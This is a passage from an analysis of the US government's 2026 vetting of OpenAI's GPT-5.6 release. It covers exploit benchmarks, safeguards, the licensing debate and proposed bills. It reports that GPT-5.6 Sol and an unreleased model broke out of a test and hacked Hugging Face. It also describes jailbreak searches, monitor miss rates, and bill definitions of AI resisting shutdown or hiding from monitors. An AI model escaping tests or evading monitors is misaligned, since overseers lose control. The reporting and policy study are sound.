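| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | 71.2% | 96.7% | No |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.9% | 57.7% | 91.8% | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 45.8% | 88.1% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.2% | 48.9% | 85.2% | No |

The term "Mythos-like" fits Sol's performance on ExploitBench, where it scored within a percentage point of Mythos Preview and far above GPT-5.5. It fits Terra poorly and Luna even less, as Luna scored below GPT-5.5 on two of the three tests. Anyone could already use GPT-5.5, so the security argument gave officials little reason to hold Luna back.

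ExploitGym is a stricter test because it gives no credit for partial success. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes a set of 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, of which OpenAI used 869. The model is given an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. Within two hours, Sol succeeded on 24.9% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 15.1%. OpenAI called that almost double, but it is an increase of about two thirds. With six hours, Sol reached 33.7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* noted on launch day that Anthropic's models had no published scores on ExploitGym, so the test couldn't settle whether Sol was "Mythos-like".

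Both tests start from flaws that people have already found. OpenAI also had Sol spend days looking for new ones in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found credible memory flaws and built some of the components of an attack. In one case it gained control over a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only turn into a crash. But in the tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, it never produced a complete working attack on its own. According to OpenAI, Sol searched widely enough but lacked judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use. The Decoder noted that Mythos had managed full attacks in a different benchmark. Sol may therefore have matched Mythos at building the components of an attack but not at completing one.

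The security firm Irregular found Sol's offensive skills equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly better. On the firm's FrontierCyber test, which requires finding and exploiting new flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the nine hardest. GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points out that each success meant breaking into a system in common use. However, GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws.

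### Whether the safeguards would hold

OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the models to refuse prohibited requests. For Sol and Terra, it added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and pause an answer that looks dangerous while another system checks it. A separate reasoning model reviews suspicious conversations, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

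OpenAI's 700,000-hour automated search for universal jailbreaks shows why testing was worthwhile, but also how little one result can prove. OpenAI tried the best jailbreak it had found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as Sol without the jailbreak (83.6%), so the jailbreak did not make the model less capable. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded 10% of the time. After OpenAI strengthened them, the rate fell to zero, but only for this one attack, which OpenAI already knew about.

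The monitoring system caught 81.6% of the risky cyber content in a deliberately difficult set of examples. OpenAI responded to concern about the missed cases by saying that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly. For the same reason, OpenAI was more worried about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

OpenAI's statement in the system card that it had found the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period" supports the officials' case. OpenAI had already agreed to a preview by then, so the wording may describe only that launch. Still, on 26 June its published safety judgement did not yet cover a public release. OpenAI also planned to use the preview to find out whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, which it would have wanted to know even without a government request.

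### Why restrict a model below "Critical"?

OpenAI's own tests put Sol below "Critical", so it is fair to ask why access to the model needed to be restricted. In cybersecurity, a "Critical" model can develop working attacks on many well-defended real systems "without human intervention", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. A "High" model falls short of that but removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws.

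The "Critical" test therefore mostly measures what a model can do alone. A foreign intelligence service would pair the model with experts who could supply the judgement that Sol lacked in the browser tests. For them, a model that finds flaws and builds half of an attack is already useful. OpenAI conceded part of this in its announcement, writing that thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It gave that uncertainty as one reason for "a phased release".

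In August, OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a related model for approved security professionals, to find two previously unknown flaws in V8. An attacker could have chained them to escape the browser's sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The discovery shows what skilled people can achieve with a model from this family. It doesn't prove what Sol could have done in June, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and to do better at some security tasks.

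The release of GPT-5.5 is harder for the officials to explain. OpenAI had also rated that model "High", but released it to the public without customer vetting. If the rating alone justified vetting, officials should have vetted GPT-5.5's customers too. Their best reply is that Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, up from 47.9% for GPT-5.5, though Irregular's results suggest a smaller improvement.

Officials also seem to have allowed a comparable model's release that same week. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that rivalled Mythos on Monday 22 June, two days before Altman told his staff about the request. The model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, slightly above the figure OpenAI gave for Sol, and met far less political resistance than Anthropic's models had. The difference makes sense if officials cared mainly about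 who could use such a model, since GPT-5.5-Cyber was for security professionals and OpenAI wanted to put Sol in ChatGPT. This would also explain why the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group. In all three cases, officials allowed selected users to have a very capable model.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI wanted the government to test its models before anyone asked the company to limit GPT-5.6. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in early June, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane told Politico that the company was pleased with Executive Order 14409 and would press President Trump to put CAISI in charge of evaluations. Lehane praised CAISI's "sophisticated testing". This is good evidence that OpenAI consented to the testing, but it doesn't show whether the company also consented to the list of customers.

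On the day of the preview, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as Teiss reported. OpenAI does pick customers itself. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, its August announcement about access for security professionals, offered approved defenders a version of Sol without the usual system-level guardrails, and GPT-5.6-Cyber for more sensitive work. So OpenAI accepts that the riskiest capabilities should go to selected users first, but objects to officials choosing those users.

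OpenAI had practical reasons for going along. A source told CNN, in a story that Hiru News republished, that OpenAI saw the limited release as a path to a public launch during a "strange moment" without a real federal framework. The company hoped to help design one and wrote that it wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases". It also told Axios that it still believed the administration had American competitiveness at heart.

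OpenAI described the preview as a "short-term step", but the government never publicly adopted that description, and the source who spoke of "models of that caliber" implied that later models would be treated the same way. OpenAI consented to thirteen days of customer vetting and publicly said that vetting should not become the "long-term default", so its consent does not extend to an ongoing practice.

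### Public support for the vetting

Few people outside the government defended the vetting. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reported that he had not seen "even a single person" do so. He opposed the policy himself, calling it "maximally terrible" in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. He also doubted that GPT-5.6 was very "Mythos-like", because reproducing one of Mythos's discoveries is easier than doing everything Mythos can do. But he took some comfort that the government had treated OpenAI much as it had treated Anthropic, which suggested that the June order was not simply an attack on one company.

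Cyber Security News (2026) suggested that the arrangement might be the industry's closest thing to a working model for cooperating with the government, at least for now. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Altman called it "a very productive process" once the public release was settled. In the same newsletter, Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer complained of "far too much confusion" about the vetting, both for the country and for AI developers.

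Mowshowitz conceded that the first few weeks of such a delay are "mostly 'free'", because developers have other work to do before a launch and many releases feel rushed anyway. He thought the danger would come if delays often stretched to months.

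## The case that it was licensing without rules

A licensing rule forbids a company from releasing a product until the government permits it. No such rule covered GPT-5.6, but critics argued that if developers won't release a frontier model until officials are satisfied, the country has "de facto" licensing, whatever the executive order says.

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers of the most capable models wait for the government's permission before releasing them.
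2. Nobody outside the government, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows what a developer has to do to get permission.
3. A developer or customer that officials turn down has nowhere to appeal.
4. Officials can therefore favour companies they like and punish those they don't, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

If developers wait for permission, the vetting is in effect a licence. It is a licence without rules because the requirements are secret and there is no appeal. Critics expect favouritism to follow, and they could be right about the danger even if officials treated OpenAI and its customers fairly.

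### Waiting for permission

The most detailed version of this case is Adam Conner's August article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. He thinks the export-control directive against Anthropic mattered most, calling it "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". On this view, officials did not need to make an explicit threat when they asked OpenAI for a smaller launch two weeks later.

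The request changed OpenAI's plans. Altman wrote on X that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. No other account of the case describes anything closer to an explicit requirement, but the claim comes from one unnamed person, and the White House's later statement contradicts it.

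Conner is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind. He points out that OpenAI had signed a contract to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems one day after the government punished Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of its own contract. He infers this from timing, but it is consistent with OpenAI's stated aim of a quick public release, since a launch against officials' wishes might have ended the way Fable's launch did.

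A dispute over Mythos had already shown the risk of not waiting. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations due to get the model, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. No published rule covered such additions, so Anthropic had not broken one. According to the Washington Post, one of the added organisations was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and the growing list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

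In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, said the big question since 12 June had been whether officials were singling out Anthropic or setting a policy for the whole industry. He concluded from the news about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that the policy was industry-wide. But two companies in two weeks is a small sample, and officials were worried about both companies' models for the same reason, their skill at hacking. At most, Lee had evidence of a licensing system for models with that skill.

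In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Sen argues that the executive order's procedure already resembled a licensing regime, and that the government used it to shape the release of two leading models within weeks. But officials had not yet set up that procedure, so Anthropic and OpenAI could not rely even on the steps in the order.

### Requirements that nobody knows

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank where Dean Ball worked, published his essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) on 26 June, the day the preview began. Ball had advised the administration while working in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two offices that made the request to OpenAI. He was also about to join OpenAI, as he had told Axios eight days earlier (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*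 (2026) gave his starting date as 6 July.

Ball stressed that the essay's views were his own, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. Readers still had reason to be wary, because his future employer wanted its model on the market. But he had taken the same view in the spring, when the company under pressure was Anthropic, and had called the limits on Mythos an improvised licensing regime. He also wrote that he had seen the executive order the same way when Trump signed it.

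In the essay, Ball called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He thought even the administration could not have said which safety measures would make it comfortable with the public release of a model as capable as Mythos.

He was right that the requirements were unpublished. It is harder to show that they didn't exist, because officials may have had criteria they didn't disclose. Their suspicions about the Korean company suggest they had at least one criterion, which was whether a company had a connection to China.

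But there are signs that officials had not settled on a standard. One official wanted Fable locked down until the government's own systems were stronger. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials demanded safeguards that nobody could get past, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. It was also unclear who was in charge. Axios reported on 18 June that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A week later, Cairncross's office was among those asking OpenAI to limit its launch.

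Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, blamed a lack of preparation. He told Politico, in remarks relayed in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), that officials had dismissed the risks and so had never hired the experts they now needed. The result, he said, was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved. Khan was comparing his successors unfavourably with the administration he had served, but Ball, from the other political side, made a similar complaint. He noted that almost nobody setting AI policy in the government had worked at a frontier developer, and that the administration had fired a new head of its AI standards centre within days.

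Ball also had a political explanation. Eye on AI's *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (2026), an edition of a Fortune newsletter, quotes him as saying that the administration's insistence that it was not regulating AI had become an excuse for vague rules. This would explain why officials published nothing, since publishing the conditions for getting a licence would contradict their denial that they were issuing licences.

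The uncertainty continued after the preview ended. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner wrote that the public still did not know which models the government's framework covered.

### No appeal

The libertarian Cato Institute argued that the informal system was "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". It compared the system with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Cato thinks the FDA is a poor model for AI, but it argued that a vetting regime created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and let companies and scientists challenge them. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private to get Fable back on the market.

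In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, the economist Samuel Hammond wrote that the country had gone from no AI regulation to "CFIUS-but-for-API-access in about a week". CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, is a group of agencies led by the Treasury that screens foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. It works case by case and mostly in confidence, it considers who the buyer is, and companies often notify it voluntarily because they fear it will undo a deal later. All of this resembles customer vetting. If anything, though, the comparison is generous to the officials who read OpenAI's list, because they cited no law and announced no deadline, whereas Congress wrote the committee's powers and deadlines into law.

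Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, accused the government of "repurposing existing legal authorities into what is effectively a backdoor licensing regime". He was speaking about Anthropic, more than a week before the GPT-5.6 preview, and his description fits that case better than OpenAI's, because officials cited no law when dealing with OpenAI. The Commerce Department had used export-control law against Fable, which Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock told Fortune that the powers in question were never meant for AI systems open to the public.

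The government's request to OpenAI was milder than its letter to Anthropic but harder to challenge in court. The letter was signed and threatened civil and criminal penalties, and a judge could have examined it. If OpenAI had sued over the request, the government could have replied, as the White House later told Axios, that release decisions belonged to the companies. OpenAI would then have had to prove that the request was backed by a threat.

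Customers had even less information. Some news reports identified the Korean company as SK Telecom, which then said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecoms company's access to Mythos when the government asked. There is no sign that the customer had a chance to answer the suspicion before losing access. If officials objected to an organisation on OpenAI's list, that organisation may not know.

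Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House to explain the rules in case it responded with export controls. One policy adviser who works with major developers described them as "walking on eggshells". Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, said on the record that there was a "real need for a formal process".

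### Room for favouritism

Ball argued that secret rules are in practice stricter for organisations the administration dislikes. Such treatment is hard to challenge because a company's lawyers need a rule to compare it with, or at least a record of how officials treated everyone else, and GPT-5.6's customers had neither.

Conner illustrates the danger with an election. Officials could secretly decide that the Republican National Committee was a "trusted partner" that should get a new model early and that the Democratic National Committee was not.

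Suppose this happened under the procedure OpenAI described. The developer puts both committees on its list, and officials give negative feedback about the Democrats. The developer can keep them and risk a longer wait for its public release, or drop them and lose one customer for a few weeks. Most companies would drop them. Since nobody publishes the list, the Democrats may never find out. If they do, the developer can blame the government's feedback, and the government can say the developer chose its own partners.

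A campaign with early access could use the better model to analyse voter data, write software or draft advertisements. A thirteen-day head start in early summer would probably help little, but a preview that ran through October of an election year could help much more. Conner presents the case as hypothetical, and there is no evidence that either party's committee was on OpenAI's list. A published criterion would largely remove the problem. If early access were limited to organisations that run critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software, neither committee would qualify.

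His other example would be harder to detect. A president could hold back one company's model while a competitor, perhaps one in which he or his family had invested, released its own. Without refusing either company, officials could finish one's tests in two weeks, take two months over the other's, and say that both reviews had been thorough. Delay alone would hurt the second company because, as Ball argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), developers recoup much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months on sale.

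Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, worried that officials might use what they knew to make money. He said the potential for insider trading and self-dealing "becomes massive" when a small group controls the timing of releases. He pointed to a March warning to White House staff not to use non-public information to bet on prediction markets.

Officials could also ask for changes to what a model says. Conner finds it easy to imagine secret demands of this kind, given the administration's order against "woke AI". Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had a similar fear before GPT-5.6 was public. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), he wrote that a government that begins by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons could end by asking a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". Mowshowitz guessed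 that officials would not politicise access much by default, but would use it as leverage in other disputes.

None of these critics has shown that officials favoured or punished anyone in the GPT-5.6 case, but they take the possibility seriously because of the earlier directive against Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, written in June before the OpenAI request, described that directive as a selective measure against "a disfavored firm" and complained that officials had put no similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

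OpenAI's standing with the administration was not secure either. On 19 July, ten days after the public release, Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that a senior official and a key adviser had attacked Ball's views on regulation. Axios thought the dispute could complicate the company's relationship with the government. Officials are entitled to disagree with Ball, and criticism is not retaliation, but without written criteria OpenAI cannot be sure that an employee's opinions won't count against its next model.

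### No gate, or a written one

The critics agree that the arrangement was bad, but some would also object to a better-run version. Loesel opposes any requirement for federal sign-off. He points to China, which in 2022 began making internet platforms register their algorithms and a year later required security assessments for public generative AI. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety. In Loesel's account, China had written rules from the start, and officials still turned them into a licensing system.

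Loesel would rather rely on voluntary testing by CAISI. GPT-5.6 is an awkward case for that proposal, because OpenAI still waited for CAISI to finish before launching the model publicly. Loesel was writing seven weeks earlier and couldn't have known this, but it suggests that even voluntary tests can become a condition of release.

R Street, another free-market institute, also disliked both the idea and the execution. It called the Fable directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed" and warned that any future administration could use the same tool against any company it found inconvenient.

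Other free-market writers are less opposed to federal rules than this suggests. Cato rejects FDA-style approval but wants Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks. The newsletter Out of Control had opposed a White House adviser's proposal for formal licensing, but its *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* considers the export controls worse because they were sudden and unexplained. It also calls for a statute, with civilian agencies in charge.

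Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Transformer went further in June, arguing that private companies should not decide alone what risks society has to bear. It said a licensing system might be necessary, but called the system that had emerged "the worst version of one". Ball thinks the risks are real and the administration is heading in roughly the right direction, but he would have independent auditors check the companies instead of having officials approve each model.

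Loesel, Conner and Transformer disagree about how much written rules would help. Cato says that the FDA can impose extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, and the FDA has plenty of rules. Publishing the criteria would not stop officials from playing favourites, but it would give the losing company grounds for a complaint to a court or to Congress. Loesel thinks that is too little protection to justify creating the power. Conner and Transformer think the government will sometimes need the power, so they want written rules for using it.

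### Thirteen days, and then a release

The preview lasted only thirteen days, which does answer the more dramatic predictions. Khan had said in late June that the administration's actions amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", but Fable and GPT-5.6 were both public within a fortnight, so any moratorium was over. The short wait does not show that OpenAI could have released the model without permission, however, and OpenAI did not know in advance how long the wait would be.

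Defenders can also say that OpenAI did get to release the model. This counts against the strongest version of Ball's complaint, because something evidently satisfied the officials, but the next developer cannot look up what satisfied them. If Altman was right that knowing the process makes the next release easier, companies that have been through the vetting have an advantage over a newcomer with its first frontier model, even if officials treat both fairly.

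The release also gave critics evidence. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) described GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model "cleared for release through a government access process". Conner wrote that the reported "green light" had formalised the practice of government approval. That goes too far, because the phrase came from an anonymous source and the White House disputed it.

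The best reply is that OpenAI received the request despite its good relations with the administration. In mid-June, there were good grounds for thinking that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic, a company it disliked. An analysis in Lawfare noted on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the action against Anthropic. Altman sat beside President Trump at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, and the request to OpenAI came the following week. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish called this "decent evidence" that the government had not just been targeting Anthropic.

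It is evidence about motive, and it does not rule out unequal treatment. Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline and then a legal order, while OpenAI got weeks of discussion and a request. The difference is partly due to timing, because Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 was not, but goodwill may also have played a part. Mowshowitz thought the process now looked "less unfair", but he still expected Anthropic to face more suspicion than OpenAI.

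This reply also supports part of Lee's argument. Officials restricted a company they were on good terms with, which gave every developer of a similar model reason to expect the same. If officials had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, the June order would have been part of a feud, and other developers could have ignored it.

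## The case for release controls set by law

Some critics of the vetting think the government should be able to hold back a dangerous model. They object that officials made up the procedure as they went along, and they want Congress to settle when the power applies, who may use it and how a company can appeal.

Mowshowitz belongs to this group, although he scorned the GPT-5.6 policy. He was glad that the administration had dropped its earlier approach, which he said imposed no restrictions, gathered no information and built no capacity. He thought the government was bound to step in around this time, and that the goal had always been for it to do so "better rather than worse". But he wrote that "we spent years not laying the groundwork", and that officials alarmed by the new models' hacking abilities therefore acted ad hoc and on misunderstandings.

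Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had given Executive Order 14409 qualified support, and a critic who writes as SE Gyges criticized him for it. Mowshowitz had warned at the time that the order's section on frontier models gave the executive "essentially unlimited leverage". Companies could decline to take part, he wrote, but "good luck dealing with the consequences if you tell the President no". He backed the order anyway because he thought the alternative was to do nothing, and he wanted it turned into law as soon as possible.

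He accepted that the challenge was fair. The abuse he had warned about had come quickly, but he denied that the order had caused it. Officials had not yet built the procedure the order called for, and he thought they would have restricted GPT-5.6 without the order. The April dispute over Mythos supports his view, since the White House opposed wider access to that model about five weeks before Trump signed the order.

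### Who was to blame

The news about GPT-5.6 started an argument over who was to blame for the government's vetting. According to Mowshowitz, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a prominent opponent of AI regulation, taunted him for getting what he wanted, then deleted the post. Matjaž Leonardis made the accusation more carefully. He wrote that safety advocates had spent months trying to "legitimise government taking control of AI", and asked why they were complaining now that it had.

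Mowshowitz replied with a comparison to Covid. In January 2020 some people warned of a pandemic and urged preparation, the government did little, and in March it improvised lockdowns. Nobody would sensibly blame the lockdowns on the people who warned. He instead held responsible Andreessen and the Trump adviser David Sacks, who had insisted until the previous month that AI models would become interchangeable commodities and that no meaningful regulation, transparency or preparation was necessary.

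On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay arguing that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Two days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's own models offline. Nobody has shown that any official relied on the essay, though the timing looks bad at first for advocates of legal controls. Officials had been resisting the spread of Mythos since April, and Amazon's jailbreak report set off the order.

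Anthropic probably had more influence through its April announcement of what Mythos could do. But the ability it described was real, and within three months OpenAI had a model that nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test of it. The government would have had to face the problem whoever raised it first.

Leonardis still has a point, because people who argue for a state power cannot choose who will exercise it or how carefully. Amodei had asked for outside testing, a short list of risks and protection against favouritism, but the officials who took control in June provided none of these. Mowshowitz conceded that the warning "you will not get the version of this that you would like" was an excellent point about government in general.

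Advocates counter that their opponents blocked earlier laws and so left officials with no choice but to improvise. The opponents did win most of the fights. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement on his first day in office. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compares state bills. Among them, the strictest proposals tended to fail, while modest disclosure laws passed.

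However, neither measure would have set out how the federal government should decide on a release, because Biden's required only reports and SB 1047 was a state bill. Not all the advocates had been asking for release controls, either. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought the risks were too unclear to regulate well. It feared that early rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so it supported transparency laws, which would at least produce evidence for better rules later.

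The opponents have a weaker case on expertise and preparation, since a government that had spent two years collecting test results might have developed a standard for judging them. But officials had seen GPT-5.6 well before the preview, and CAISI had experience testing unreleased models. They lacked an agreed standard and one person with the authority to make the final decision. The administration had seventeen months to set a standard and choose that person, and the defeat of legislation did not prevent it from doing so.

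### May the government stop a release?

Three weeks before the preview, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

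In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint line by line and found that "mandatory" had come to mean something closer to "advisory". Publicity and the threat of lawsuits might discipline a developer in most cases, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. She also objected to the deadline because more models would be released untested as CAISI became busier. She suggested a short extension instead of automatic permission.

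Amodei wanted a real power to stop a release. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep on the ground, and the details are in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). It covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would examine the developer's models and publish a review. A government agency could then step in if it found one of four failures:

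1. The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. It might have to go to court for every remedy and might be barred from acting on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. These are options for legislators to combine, and Anthropic would accept a lighter version at first.

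In October, Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic draft bill with a much more definite threshold. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

By November, Amodei wanted the law to regulate AI companies' internal work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working within each company, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower frontier development generally. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause. These rules would apply before a model had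 any customers, whereas the vetting of GPT-5.6 left OpenAI free to use the model in-house. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists its main provisions on frontier AI: public reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, independent verification, whistleblower protection, and a three-year ban on state frontier-safety laws.

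DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. LawAI called it the best attempt so far at a lawful and democratically legitimate federal framework, but advised Congress not to pass it as written. LawAI wanted the draft to displace fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

Seven weeks later, the sponsors turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which contained a stronger power. Its Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would last 45 days provisionally and 90 once final, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The company would get an expedited hearing at which the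 government would have to prove its case. According to the Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), which sets out these terms, the bill would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk in any other way.

The Canary Institute admired the speed of the work but objected that the bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security without providing any money, and that officials could not demand documents from a developer. Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the whole bill, worried in *AI #179 Part 2* that if the Under Secretary had no interest in enforcing it, nobody else could, because it would also permanently stop states from acting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the bill for still letting the developer decide first whether a risky model's benefits outweighed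 its dangers.

A second bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is narrower. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a "covered incident". A covered incident is one in which an AI system has resisted a shutdown, hidden what it was doing from a monitoring system, escaped control, or done something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.

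Lieu presented the bill as a response to both models that go rogue and models with weak guardrails, and named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as examples of the second problem. The bill's text doesn't fit those examples well. Fable's problem was a jailbreak, no model had resisted or hurt anyone, and the bill's definition excludes structured testing.

It may not fit the other problem perfectly either. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawyers could dispute whether this happened during testing, since the test arguably ended when the models got out.

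Conner considers both bills early attempts. He would let the president temporarily restrict a model, but with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. He wants these protections to apply "regardless of the authority used", so that officials couldn't avoid them by using export controls instead. He doesn't specify what would trigger the power or how many days a restriction could last.

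| Proposal | What would permit a restriction | Who decides | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing; CAISI only advises | Developer | Deadline for CAISI, length open | Not needed |
| Anthropic's June framework | One of four listed failures | Agency, or a court at its request | Open | Fast-track court review |
| Great American AI Act draft | No shutdown power; reports and verification | Developer | None | Not needed |
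| FRONTIER Act | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Expedited hearing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary, consulting two other officials | None | Petition within 48 hours; federal appeals court |
| Conner's proposal | Open | President | Temporary, length open | Courts, possibly Congress |
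| California's SB 53 | Nothing; disclosure only | Developer | None | Not needed |

None of the federal proposals is law. The Great American AI Act never went beyond a draft for comment. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. There is no public sign that the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has moved since its introduction on 23 July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework.

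Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to senior administration officials on 3 August, according to Spencer Fane. They asked what standards and legal powers the government was already using to restrict models, and how a company could challenge a decision.

### California's alternative

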